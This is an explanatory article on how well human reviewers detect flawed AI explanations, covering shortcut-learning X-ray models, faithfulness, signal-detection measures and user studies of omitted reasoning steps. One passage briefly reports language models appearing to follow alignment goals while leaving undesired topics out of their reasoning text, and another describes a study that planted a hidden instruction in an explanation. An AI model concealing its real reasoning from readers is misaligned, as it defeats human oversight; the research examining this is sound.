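# Whether human reviewers catch errors in AI explanations when the decisive evidence is inconspicuous

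## What reviewers check and what counts as catching an error

AI systems often give reasons for their answers, and people are expected to check them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, note that laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for people to oversee AI in high-risk settings. An explanation helps with oversight only if the reader notices when it is wrong. Experiments can measure how often readers notice, which depends partly on how easy the decisive evidence is to see.

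A neural network could correctly diagnose pneumonia from a chest X-ray because of a small metal tag in the corner of the image. Radiology technicians place these tags on patients to mark left and right, and the tags often differ between hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was right on 22,050 of 22,062 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the tags were among its strongest cues. That network was not trained to detect pneumonia, but the hospital system was a strong predictor of the disease, which appeared in 34.2% of images from the Mount Sinai hospital system and 1.2% of NIH images. Ranking the images by hospital system alone gave an area under the curve of 0.861, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect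 ranking.

Two years later, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that COVID-19 detectors relied on such tags. They trained networks using the same approach as several published systems, then swapped the left/right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the positive image's marker and fell for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the odds less. Such a marker is a spurious signal, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task.

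### The kinds of explanation

A saliency map is an image overlay that marks the regions a model apparently relied on. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of these maps and notes that they show which parts of an image a model used, but not how it used them. For example, a red patch over the lower left lung could mean that the network found a cloudy area or that it found a rib.

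Concept-based explanations are meant to supply the "what". Some name a concept in words, and others show more images that activate it in a similar way. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) had participants work with one system of each kind. PIP-Net displays the ten image patches that best match each concept, and Post-hoc CBM lists concepts as text. Participants had to mark the concepts that should not affect the classification. Their instructions gave the standard example of a wolf detector that learned to respond to snow because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in it. Explanations by example are simpler still, since they show similar past cases next to the new one and leave the reader to work out what the cases share.

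Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, distinguish two forms of written rationale: words extracted from the input and text the model composes freely. Reasoning text, also called chain of thought, looks like a rationale, but a language model writes it step by step before its answer, and readers tend to assume it shows how the model actually reached that answer.

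A feature description concerns a part of the model rather than a single answer. It is a short text, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s", that describes what a neuron or other internal unit responds to. A second language model usually writes it from inputs that strongly activate the unit. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote descriptions for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. A model then predicted each neuron's activity from its description, and only about 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, where the maximum is 1. Researchers have since extended the method to other internal units, but Feldhus and Kopf still see a need for stricter causal tests of the results.

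### Three things that can be wrong

Suppose the network diagnoses pneumonia and gives a written rationale that the lower right lung is cloudy. The patient may have something else, or the lung may be clear. The rationale also implies that the cloudiness led the network to its diagnosis, which can be false even when the lung is cloudy and the patient has pneumonia.

A wrong diagnosis and a wrong explanation of the network's output need different checks. A radiologist can check the diagnosis by looking at the lung, and a laboratory test can help confirm it. But neither check shows what influenced the network, so DeGrave and colleagues had to alter images and run them through the model again.

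An explanation is faithful if it correctly states what led the model to its answer. It is plausible if it seems convincing to a reader, whether or not it is faithful or true. The distinction goes back to a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, and most later work on explanations has kept it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that a fluent, persuasive but unfaithful explanation can hide a model's use of a spurious signal. *State over Tokens* (2025) applies the distinction to reasoning text, which often presents a valid path to the solution but is not reliably the path the model took.

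Faithfulness also comes in degrees. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this point about a technique that puts a model's internal state into words. A description saying that the model is deciding to soften bad news sounds reasonable but could still be unfaithful. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), research on hallucination uses "faithfulness" in a different sense, for whether an output sticks to the user's input rather than whether it reports the model's own reasons.

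Suppose a saliency map for the opening case highlights the corner tag. The map faithfully shows what moved the model, but the tag is a bad reason to think the patient has pneumonia. That makes the map useful, because a reviewer who sees it learns that something is off. A rationale about cloudy lungs would have been far more plausible and would have hidden the problem. "Wrong explanation" therefore has to cover both a bad reason for the answer and a false account of what moved the model. The table crosses right and wrong explanations with right and wrong answers.

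| | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | The patient has pneumonia. The rationale cites a cloudy patch that is there and that moved the network. | The patient has pneumonia. The rationale cites the cloudy patch, but the corner tag moved the network. |
| Answer wrong | The cloudy patch is there and did move the network, but heart failure caused it. | The patient is healthy. The rationale cites a cloudy patch that does not exist. |

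An explanation can be right even when the answer is wrong, because good evidence sometimes supports a wrong answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) similarly notes that a language model can give an incorrect answer together with a faithful account of its reasoning.

A wrong explanation is hardest to catch when the model's answer is right, because no visible mistake prompts anyone to look again and accuracy scores count the case as a success. In 2024, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* examined only X-rays that a network had correctly labelled as COVID-19. Some of the saliency maps highlighted heart-monitor wiring, breathing tubes and written annotations as well as the lungs.

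Testing at another hospital is the usual remedy, and it does find many shortcuts. The networks in DeGrave and colleagues' experiments lost half their predictive performance when tested this way. But some of the remaining half may also have come from shortcuts, since cues such as how the patient was positioned carried over from one dataset to the other. Errors from these shortcuts appear later, when the cue no longer coincides with the disease.

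A reviewer might try to sort good answers from bad by how the explanation looks. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested a version of this on 303,768 decisions from each of two networks. They measured how strongly each saliency map concentrated on the chest, which is roughly what makes a map look anatomically sensible, and whether that score separated correct positive findings from false ones. For one network, the area under the curve was at chance at the training hospital (0.484) and at Stanford (0.487), and was 0.618 at two hospitals in Hanoi. The network's own confidence did better at all three sites, with values from 0.607 to 0.685. The maps did depend on what the network had learned, since they changed when the researchers randomised its weights.

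The study had no human readers, so it didn't measure what a radiologist would notice. It does show that a sensible-looking map is weak evidence for the answer beside it. Confidence is a warning sign only for wrong answers, because a network that relies on a dependable tag in the corner of the image can be both confident and correct.

### Decisive cues and inconspicuous evidence

The decisive cue is the evidence that shows whether an explanation is right or wrong, and it depends on the error in question. For example, the corner tag almost fully explains why the network answered as it did, but it doesn't show whether the patient is ill.

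Salience is how readily something draws a reader's attention, and it varies independently of decisiveness. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest tube. The tube is obvious on an X-ray, while the collapse itself can be subtle. Zech and colleagues warn that a network might learn to detect the tubes and would then miss emergency department patients who don't have one yet. A reviewer checking whether the lung is collapsed now will readily notice the tube, but it settles little. The decisive evidence is the faint sign at the edge of the lung. In other cases, the decisive cue is also the most eye-catching thing in view, as when a saliency map has one bright spot over the tag and nothing over the lungs. (Despite its name, a saliency map concerns what a model relied on, not what a reader notices.) Much of the faint detail on an X-ray is neither salient nor decisive.

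Evidence can be easy to miss for different reasons. The four kinds below are a working division and do not come from any of the works cited.

Some decisive cues are absent from the explanation, as when a rationale discusses the lungs but never mentions the tag, or an argument omits a needed premise or step. The reviewer must then think of the missing piece unprompted, and experiments on missing steps measure this ability. *State over Tokens* cites a controlled study in which language models seemed to follow alignment goals while leaving the undesired topics out of their reasoning text.

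Other cues are present but faint, as with the X-ray networks. Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspect the cause is small differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images. A signal like that is spread across the image, so a reader can't spot it in any one place.

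A cue may also be visible only when several items are compared. The markers in DeGrave and colleagues' images differed in style between the COVID-positive and COVID-negative collections, but on any single X-ray the marker looks ordinary. The pattern appears only when someone compares several positives with several negatives, which a reviewer who judges one case at a time never does.

Finally, a cue can be in plain sight without the reviewer knowing that it matters. Zech and colleagues found that a network could correctly tell inpatient X-rays from emergency-department ones at Mount Sinai on all 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images in inverted colours, with distinctive text on them. The researchers noticed this only after going through the images by hand, and it mattered because pneumonia was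 more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). In a related finding, *When more precision is worse* (2026) reports that people reading concept-based explanations did not seem to care whether the AI had taken in the background of a scene.

The reason a reviewer misses a cue can depend on the type of explanation. A rationale that discusses only the lungs omits the tag in the corner of the X-ray. A saliency map may show the tag clearly, but a reviewer who doesn't know that tags differ between hospitals may not realize why it matters.

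### Measuring detection

The detection rate is the share of flawed explanations that reviewers flag. This rate alone can't show whether reviewers can tell flawed explanations from sound ones, because a reviewer who flags everything scores 100%. Reviewers therefore also have to see sound explanations, and the share of those they flag is the false-alarm rate. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives a parallel from memory research. A person who claims to recognize all 25 faces from an earlier list may have a superb memory or none at all, so the test has to include faces that were not on the list.

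Signal detection theory combines the two rates into one measure of how well a reviewer tells flawed from sound explanations and another of how willing the reviewer is to flag. It assumes that each explanation produces some amount of suspicion and that the reviewer flags it when the suspicion passes a threshold. Flawed explanations produce more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups:

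d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into the point on the bell curve below which that share of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A reviewer who cannot tell flawed explanations from sound ones flags both at the same rate and has a d′ of zero.

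The criterion, c, describes how much suspicion the reviewer needs before flagging:

c = −[z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

When c is zero, the reviewer leans neither way. A negative value means the reviewer readily flags on slight suspicion, and a positive value means the reviewer holds back. The minus sign follows Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999). They mention that some authors omit it, which reverses what positive and negative values mean. The meaning also depends on which response counts as "yes". In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a negative c means a tendency to accept the AI's advice.

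Suppose Anna and Ben each review 100 flawed and 100 sound explanations, and each flags 84 of the flawed ones. Anna also flags 16 of the sound ones, while Ben flags 50. Anna's d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2, and her criterion is −[1 + (−1)]/2 = 0. Ben's d′ is 1 − 0 = 1, and his criterion is −[1 + 0]/2 = −0.5. Anna is much better at telling flawed explanations from sound ones, and Ben matches her detection rate only because he is more willing to flag explanations. If 50 explanations in 1,000 are flawed, both would catch 42, but Anna would raise 152 false alarms and Ben 475.

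Some AI reviewers are as lopsided as Ben. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models review restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The evidence against a bad recommendation was always visible. The reviewers flagged between 99% and 100% of the bad recommendations, however the recommending system appeared to describe its checking. But as that description grew more detailed, the most susceptible reviewer went from rejecting 58% of the good recommendations to rejecting 96%. Detection rates alone would have made this look like excellent review. An experiment on models cannot show whether people react to detailed descriptions in the same way.

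The formulas assume that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for flawed and sound explanations. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal widths as especially doubtful. If the assumption fails, d′ shifts with the criterion. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite z, so researchers adjust them slightly. Wixted's correction, for example, turns 25 catches out of 25 into a rate of 0.98.

### Measures that miss error detection

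Many studies of AI explanations report how much people trusted the system, how often they agreed with it, or how accurate their final decisions were, but none of these is a measure of error detection.

A trust rating is usually an opinion about a system as a whole, so it can rise even when the reviewer misses every flawed explanation. That rise can be justified if most of the explanations are sound. Müller notes that saliency maps have often raised people's stated trust in an AI without improving how well people and the AI performed together, and that ratings and measured performance can differ systematically.

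How often a reviewer agrees with an AI depends on both the reviewer's ability to tell good advice from bad and their general tendency to accept advice. *Beyond AI advice* therefore models the two separately. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and a reviewer accepts every answer. The reviewer's decisions are 90% accurate, but only because the AI's answers are. The reviewer has caught none of the ten errors, and accepting those wrong answers is overreliance.

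Final accuracy is also misleading when the AI's answer is right but its explanation is wrong. A reviewer who overlooks the bad reason and accepts the answer scores higher than one who spots it and rejects the answer. Something similar seems to happen in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), a set of user studies with a model that first detects named concepts in an image and then uses them to classify it. The results suggest that wrongly detected concepts can lead people to reject correct predictions. This lowers those people's accuracy scores, even though they may well have been checking the explanations properly.

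Equally accurate groups can also differ in how much evidence they need before they answer yes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people decide whether a given theme ran through a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with AI help but without a recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion (c) did. People who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before saying the theme was present, with c lower by 0.19 to 0.34 than among people working alone. Those who only explored the evidence stayed close to the unaided group. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but no different criterion. The task used word puzzles, not explanations, so the size of the shift may not carry over to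 reviewers. An experiment on reviewers would still need to record false alarms as well as catches to detect such a shift.

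## When the explanation leaves out a needed step

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded when people caught errors in a model's reasoning and when they reported errors that weren't there. Some of the reasoning texts left out a step that the conclusion needed. The researchers recruited 800 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and showed each person one case. Each case included a photograph, a short description of an everyday situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's verdict. Participants said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error". They also rated, on seven-point scales, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements without human review.

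The 400 situations came from MORALISE, a collection of image-and-text moral scenarios labeled with the verdict most human annotators gave. GPT-4 wrote two arguments for each situation, one leading to the majority verdict and one to the opposite verdict. The researchers read all 800 arguments and regenerated any that had a flaw.

The researchers then made flawed versions with as few changes as possible. A model scored how much the verdict depended on each sentence. To create an omission, the researchers deleted an important sentence and edited the surrounding text so that it still read smoothly. To create a contradiction, they reversed the claim in such a sentence so that it conflicted with an earlier step. To create an invented detail, they added something plausible that neither the photograph nor the description supported. A model checked that each edited text contained only the intended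 flaw, and two human annotators reviewed a sample of 120.

Suppose the photograph shows a man wheeling a bicycle out of a shed, and the description says that his neighbour asked him to fetch it. Clean reasoning would mention that the bicycle belongs to the neighbour, that the neighbour asked for it, and that taking something with permission is not theft. Deleting the request leaves an explanation that still reads smoothly and reaches a sensible verdict. A contradictory version might state that nobody had asked the man to take the bicycle, and a version with an invented detail might mention a name tag on the handlebars.

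### How often people noticed

About 100 people saw each combination of verdict and text. The table shows the share who reported an error, with d′ calculated from the overall rates.

| Reasoning text | Verdict matches the majority | Verdict goes against the majority | Overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% | 15.5% | |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 69.0% | 1.51 |
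| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 66.3% | 1.44 |

For omissions, z(0.394) is −0.27 and z(0.155) is −1.02, a difference of 0.75. People were about half as good at telling texts with an omission from clean texts as they were with the other two flaws. Haste probably doesn't explain this, because the median participant spent 6.8 minutes on one case and the researchers excluded anyone who finished in under a minute.

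These d′ values are approximate because the measure is meant for one reviewer who judges many items, and here each person judged only one. The rates therefore mix cautious people with suspicious ones, which usually makes d′ smaller than it is for a typical individual.

The overall rates also combine verdicts that matched the majority view with verdicts that went against it. For omissions, d′ was about 1.26 when the verdict matched the majority view and only 0.56 when it didn't. People flagged more of the omissions when the verdict went against the majority (48% versus 31%), but they also flagged more of everything else, including clean texts. Such verdicts therefore made people more willing to report an error without making them better at finding one. The 1.26 estimate is uncertain because only about four people flagged a clean text in that condition. If eight had, d′ would have been 0.91.

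The 27% is also a slightly odd false-alarm rate, because when most people reject a verdict, most probably also reject something in the reasoning that led to it, and it isn't unreasonable to call that an error. Omissions were still the hardest flaw to catch under both verdicts.

### What an approval is worth

A reviewer's approval is useful to the extent that approved explanations are flawed less often than unreviewed ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 explanations are flawed. At the overall rates in the table, reviewers pass 676 of the 800 sound explanations. If the flaws are omissions, reviewers also pass 121 of the 200 flawed explanations, so about 15% of the approved explanations are flawed, a small improvement on the 20% before review. If the flaws are contradictions, reviewers pass 62 of the flawed explanations, and about 8% of the approved ones are flawed.

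The 15% comes out the same with the rates for majority verdicts as with those for minority verdicts, but a flag is more reliable when the verdict matches the majority view. In that case, reviewers flag 62 explanations with an omission and 32 sound ones, so a flag is right about two times in three. When the verdict goes against the majority, they flag 96 with an omission and 216 sound ones, so a flag is right less than one time in three.

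Approval is probably weaker evidence of sound reasoning in ordinary use than in this study, because Park and colleagues asked participants directly whether the reasoning contained an error. Few people who read a chatbot's reasoning are asked that.

### Confident wording, agreement and trust

Park and colleagues also varied how sure the model sounded. They had GPT-4 add hedged words such as "perhaps", neutral ones such as "likely", or confident ones such as "definitely", without changing the content of the reasoning. People reported an error in 50.4% of hedged texts, 47.0% of neutral texts and 40.5% of confident ones. The difference between hedged and neutral texts is small, and in the first version of the paper people reported errors more often in neutral texts than in hedged ones. In both versions, they reported errors least often in confident texts. The drop from neutral to confident wording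 was largest for omissions, at up to ten percentage points.

Park and colleagues call the three tone figures detection rates, but they seem to include the clean texts. The detection rates for the three flaws average about 58%, well above any of the tone figures, and adding the clean texts lowers that average to about 48%. If the tone figures do include clean texts, confident wording may have made people less willing to report errors in general, and the figures don't show that it made them worse at telling flawed texts from clean ones. Either way, more omissions go unreported when the wording is confident. Models also tend to produce confident wording. In an analysis of six models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, the researchers found emphatic words in 23–36% of outputs and hedges in only 4–9%.

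People who agreed with the verdict tended to trust the system (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect). Those who reported an error tended to agree with the verdict less (−0.29) and trust the system less (−0.45). The paper's abstract interprets this as people equating trust with getting an answer they like, and the evidence for that interpretation is fairly strong.

The link between agreement and missed errors is much weaker than the discussion of it suggests. The overall correlation between agreement and reported errors is −0.29, but it shrinks to −0.15 among people who saw a majority verdict and −0.20 among those who saw a minority one. Part of the overall correlation arises because minority verdicts lowered agreement and raised the number of reported errors. The correlations also don't show that agreement causes inattention. Someone may agree less because they spotted an error, and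 a generally suspicious person will both report more errors and agree less often. The researchers randomly assigned the verdicts but not agreement, so the design establishes a causal effect only for the verdicts.

Many people who missed an omission went on to rely on the model. In the main results, 27.5% of people missed an omission and still reported high reliance. An appendix, which counts anyone who scored at least 5 out of 7 on either agreement or trust as relying on the model, gives 42% for majority verdicts and 35% for minority ones. The paper does not reconcile these figures, and the appendix's margins of error are narrower than 100 people per condition would allow, so the exact share is uncertain. It is clearer that this happened more often with omissions than with the other flaws. In the same appendix, between 9% and 14% of people missed a contradiction or an invented detail and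 still relied on the model.

Average ratings also changed less for omissions than for contradictions. With a majority verdict, deleting a step lowered agreement from 5.86 to 5.15 and trust from 4.45 to 3.72, while a contradiction lowered them to 4.62 and 3.10.

### Models given the same task

The researchers also had a model look for errors in the edited texts, using three prompts. The generic prompt used the same question the human participants answered. Another defined omissions, contradictions and invented details and had the model identify which of them, if any, the text contained. The last added an instruction to check whether a premise needed for the verdict was missing.

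| Prompt | Omissions flagged | Clean texts flagged | d′ | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic question | 31% | 20% | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| With definitions | 79% | 20% | 1.65 | 0.02 |
| Aimed at omissions | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |

With the generic question, the model did about as well as people on contradictions (d′ of 1.52 against 1.51) and clearly worse on omissions (0.35 against 0.75). The definitions raised the detection rate for omissions by 48 percentage points without changing the false-alarm rate.

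With the prompt aimed at omissions, the model caught more of them than it did with the definitions, but it also flagged half of the clean texts. Its d′ fell from 1.65 to 1.28 and its criterion from about zero to −0.64, so the extra catches came from a greater willingness to flag rather than better discrimination. In the earlier example of 1,000 explanations with 200 omissions, switching from the definitions to the targeted prompt cuts the flawed share of approved explanations from about 6% to 5%, but raises the number of sound explanations flagged from 160 to 400. The model also became worse at catching the other flaws, and its catch rate for contradictions fell from 98% to 82%.

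The 79% may be a little high. When building the test, the researchers kept an edited text only if a model found the intended flaw in it, so the hardest omissions may have been left out. Rewording also does not always help this much. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found that new wording mostly changed how readily AI judges flagged clinical notes. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models were poor at noticing deleted text even in a simple test.

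These results also raise a doubt about the human results. The participants answered only the generic question, and a missing step is not obviously "a factual or logical error". About 61% of the people who read a text with an omission reported no error, but some of them may have seen the gap and thought it didn't count. Giving people the same definitions would show how many missed the gap and how many saw it but didn't consider it an error.

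### How common omissions are

A weakness at spotting skipped steps matters more if models skip steps often. Park and colleagues had a model label the reasoning of six newer systems, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and report omissions in 56–68% of the explanations they examined. But they also report a flaw of any kind in only 19–26% of GPT-5.2's explanations, depending on how they asked for them, so 56–68% is more likely the share of errors that were omissions.

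The labels are a bigger problem. The labelling model used the prompt with definitions, which wrongly flagged 20% of clean texts. At that rate, a system that made no mistakes would appear to have flaws in about a fifth of its explanations, which is roughly GPT-5.2's score. Many of the supposed errors could therefore be false alarms. These would probably be labelled as omissions more often than as anything else, because two labelling models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, disagreed mostly about subtle omissions. Human annotators agreed with 92% of a sample of labels for the older systems, but this is weak evidence that the labels on GPT-5.2's explanations are accurate.

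Audits of AI-written medical notes give better evidence that omissions are common, though a note is a record, not an explanation of an answer. Fox and colleagues cite three human audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians wrote 147 comments on AI summaries of patients' records. When they complained of inaccuracy, they mentioned missing information more often than invented information.

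### Whether every missed omission is an error

People often leave out steps when they explain something. Someone who says "it's pouring, so the match is off" has not said that matches stop for heavy rain, and no listener would call this a mistake. The participants in Park and colleagues' study still had the photograph and the description in front of them. A participant who already knew that the neighbour had asked for the bicycle could easily fill in the deleted sentence and reasonably report that the reasoning was fine. Park and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some of the omissions may have seemed "too obvious to mention".

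The researchers' own checks give the objection some support. When they reviewed the clean texts, they agreed on 96.6% of their judgements, and most of the disagreements were about whether a step was really missing. Even people who had read the texts closely and had the definitions available could not always tell an omission from ordinary brevity.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a similar difficulty in an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes, which found six omissions and one invention. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for the cases with omissions, and 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. The paper concludes that the missing items were not critical to safety, which is plausible, but the physicians could also have made the same mistake as the model. The invention described a splint and a dressing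 that the patient never received, and five of the six physicians removed it.

The possibility that some of the deleted steps were harmless probably explains part of the gap between omissions and contradictions, but not all of it. As a rough calculation, suppose people flagged texts with harmless deletions at the same rate as clean texts, 15.5%. If a quarter of the deletions were harmless, people caught about 47% of the real omissions, and if half were harmless, they caught about 63%. Real omissions would be as easy to catch as contradictions only if about 55% of the deletions were harmless. That seems too high, because the researchers chose sentences that the verdict depended on. An automatic test for missing steps also detected a large change after the deletions, and Park and colleagues report that omissions remained among the strongest predictors of misplaced trust after they excluded the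 borderline cases.

Whether a missing step matters also depends on what the reviewer is checking. Suppose a model's rationale goes straight from a cloudy lung to pneumonia and never considers heart failure. A radiologist who silently rules out heart failure has filled in the missing step, and the diagnosis may be sound. But if the aim is to find out whether the model can be trusted to work without supervision, the radiologist has credited it with a step it may never have taken. Park and colleagues asked about this kind of trust, so a gap mattered to their question even if readers could fill it themselves.

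Another study poses a different challenge, because doctors found omissions no harder to catch than other errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the experiment, which Biro and colleagues published in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. On average, the physicians left two thirds of the flawed drafts uncorrected, and only one physician fixed all four. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of both omissions and objective errors.

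The comparison between the two kinds of error is weak because there were only four flawed drafts. The physicians also had to correct the drafts without anyone asking them whether something was wrong. Still, the result suggests that omissions are not always harder to catch than other errors. The difference may depend on where the decisive evidence is. A reader can find a contradiction in a moral argument by comparing two sentences on the page, but a wrong statement in a reply to a patient may look ordinary until the doctor checks it against the record. That check requires outside knowledge, as spotting an omission does. If this is right, the omission gap in Park and colleagues' data is partly due to how easy their other flaws were to catch.

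### What people learn from a wrong explanation

A reviewer who accepts a right answer for a wrong reason may apply that reason to the next case. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested this with explanations that gave false reasons rather than ones that left steps out. They asked 160 people to sort photographs of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian architecture, a task most people find hard. Everyone classified six buildings alone, then twelve with their group's help, if any, then six more alone. One group of 40 had no help, a second saw an AI's answer, a third saw the answer with a correct explanation, and the fourth saw it with an incorrect one.

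The AI's answer was always right. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and the incorrect ones justified the answer with features of a different style. The researchers made sure that readers could not spot the error from the photograph alone. Readers needed to know which features go with which style, and they could look this up at any time during the twelve assisted cases by clicking a button.

| Group | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, alone | Reasoning score |
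|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model gave them a reasoning score by grading the descriptions against the true characteristics. Its grades agreed reasonably well with those of two human graders. People who had read incorrect explanations scored lower than people who had seen only the AI's answers, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons). They also scored lower than people who had read correct explanations and people who had no help, but either of these differences could be due to chance.

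The abstract goes further and reports that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task later. The data do not really support this. Spitzer and colleagues predicted that the group given incorrect explanations would do worse on the last six buildings, but the test of that prediction was not significant. That group scored nine percentage points below the group given correct explanations (p = 0.085) but only two below the group given no explanations, and well above the people who had no help. The paper also cites the drop in accuracy once the AI was gone, but that drop was almost the same with incorrect explanations as with none, and much of it must come from losing advice that was always right.

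The better-supported finding is that people given incorrect explanations learned to classify the buildings about as well as people who saw only the answers, but were worse at saying what distinguishes the styles. This finding is narrow because the participants were beginners who saw twelve examples in about 15 minutes, and those given incorrect explanations saw no correct ones. Longer exposure might do more damage, or it might give people more chances to notice the errors.

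The experiment did not ask participants whether they thought an explanation was wrong, so it has no detection rate, but the accuracy figures hint that some of them noticed. With the AI's help, the group shown incorrect explanations was right less often than the group shown correct ones (86.0% against 92.5%). Since the AI's answers were always correct, every mistake meant rejecting a correct answer. Some of the people who rejected the AI's answer about a building may have seen that the explanation did not fit and reasonably concluded that the answer was wrong too. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, also found that incorrect explanations changed how people relied on an AI, in a bird identification task with 136 participants.

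## When the telling evidence is shown but easy to overlook

Reviewers can miss evidence that an explanation shows, as well as steps it leaves out. When a saliency map marks a hospital tag on an X-ray, one radiologist may never look at that corner of the image, while another may see the mark and assume the tag is harmless. A brighter mark would help only the first radiologist. If an experiment records only the final decision, researchers can't tell which error occurred, though the experiment's design sometimes indicates which is more likely.

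### Explanations that people barely read

The simplest way to overlook a cue is to skip the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found by accident that people do this. They asked people online to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants studied a table of data about each student and made a prediction. They then saw an AI's suggestion, in most groups with an explanation of which data had influenced it, and predicted again.

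In one round, the researchers used an explanation containing a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer. Of the people who saw that explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction. Across the study, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases.

They weren't simply careless, since their accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it, and the quickest final decisions were at least as accurate as the slowest. Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid the instruction "too well". Some people may also have read it and refused to enter an answer they knew was wrong.

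People spent about 46% less time on their final choice when the AI agreed with their first one, and the AI agreed with everyone who saw the hidden instruction. The 87% figure therefore comes from the situation in which people look least. Reviewers are in the same situation when they have already reached the right answer themselves and the AI gives that answer with a wrong explanation.

### Models trained to rely on a tag, a stripe or a blur

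Reading the explanation helps only if the decisive cue is in it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations expose a fault that the reviewer doesn't already suspect. Demonstrations like the wolf detector that relied on snow had made explanations look effective at this, but people had struggled in user studies. The researchers note that the successes often involved signals somebody already knew about or suspected.

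They trained image classifiers on three tasks: judging a child's age group from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray and naming a dog's breed. For each task, they added a spurious signal to the training images of one class only. The signal was a visible hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. In one version, every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty class carried the tag.

To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they calculated a spurious score. They added the signal to images that lacked it and that the model had not placed in the marked class, and measured how often the model switched to that class. If adding the tag to 100 such X-rays makes the model call 90 of them pre-pubertal, the score is 0.90. They counted models that scored above 0.85 as faulty and models that scored below 0.1 for every class and every signal as sound.

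The researchers therefore knew what a good explanation should reveal. They tested four methods of making saliency maps and compared the maps using a standard index of visual similarity. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across the four methods and three tasks.

| Measure | What it compares | What a high score means | Tag | Blur |
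|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The faulty model's map of an image with the signal, and an ideal map that marks only the signal | The map exposes the signal | 0.47–0.88 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Cause for concern | The faulty and sound models' maps of an image without the signal | The faulty model looks normal | 0.32–0.75 | 0.22–0.71 |
| False alarm | The sound and faulty models' maps of an image with the signal | The sound model looks faulty | 0.45–0.73 | 0.33–0.73 |

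The stripe gave much the same results as the tag. Results for the blur were far worse on the known-signal measure, because the maps barely marked the blurred background even when the model depended on it. Being more careful wouldn't help a reviewer who had only those maps, so this result doesn't measure how well people notice faint evidence.

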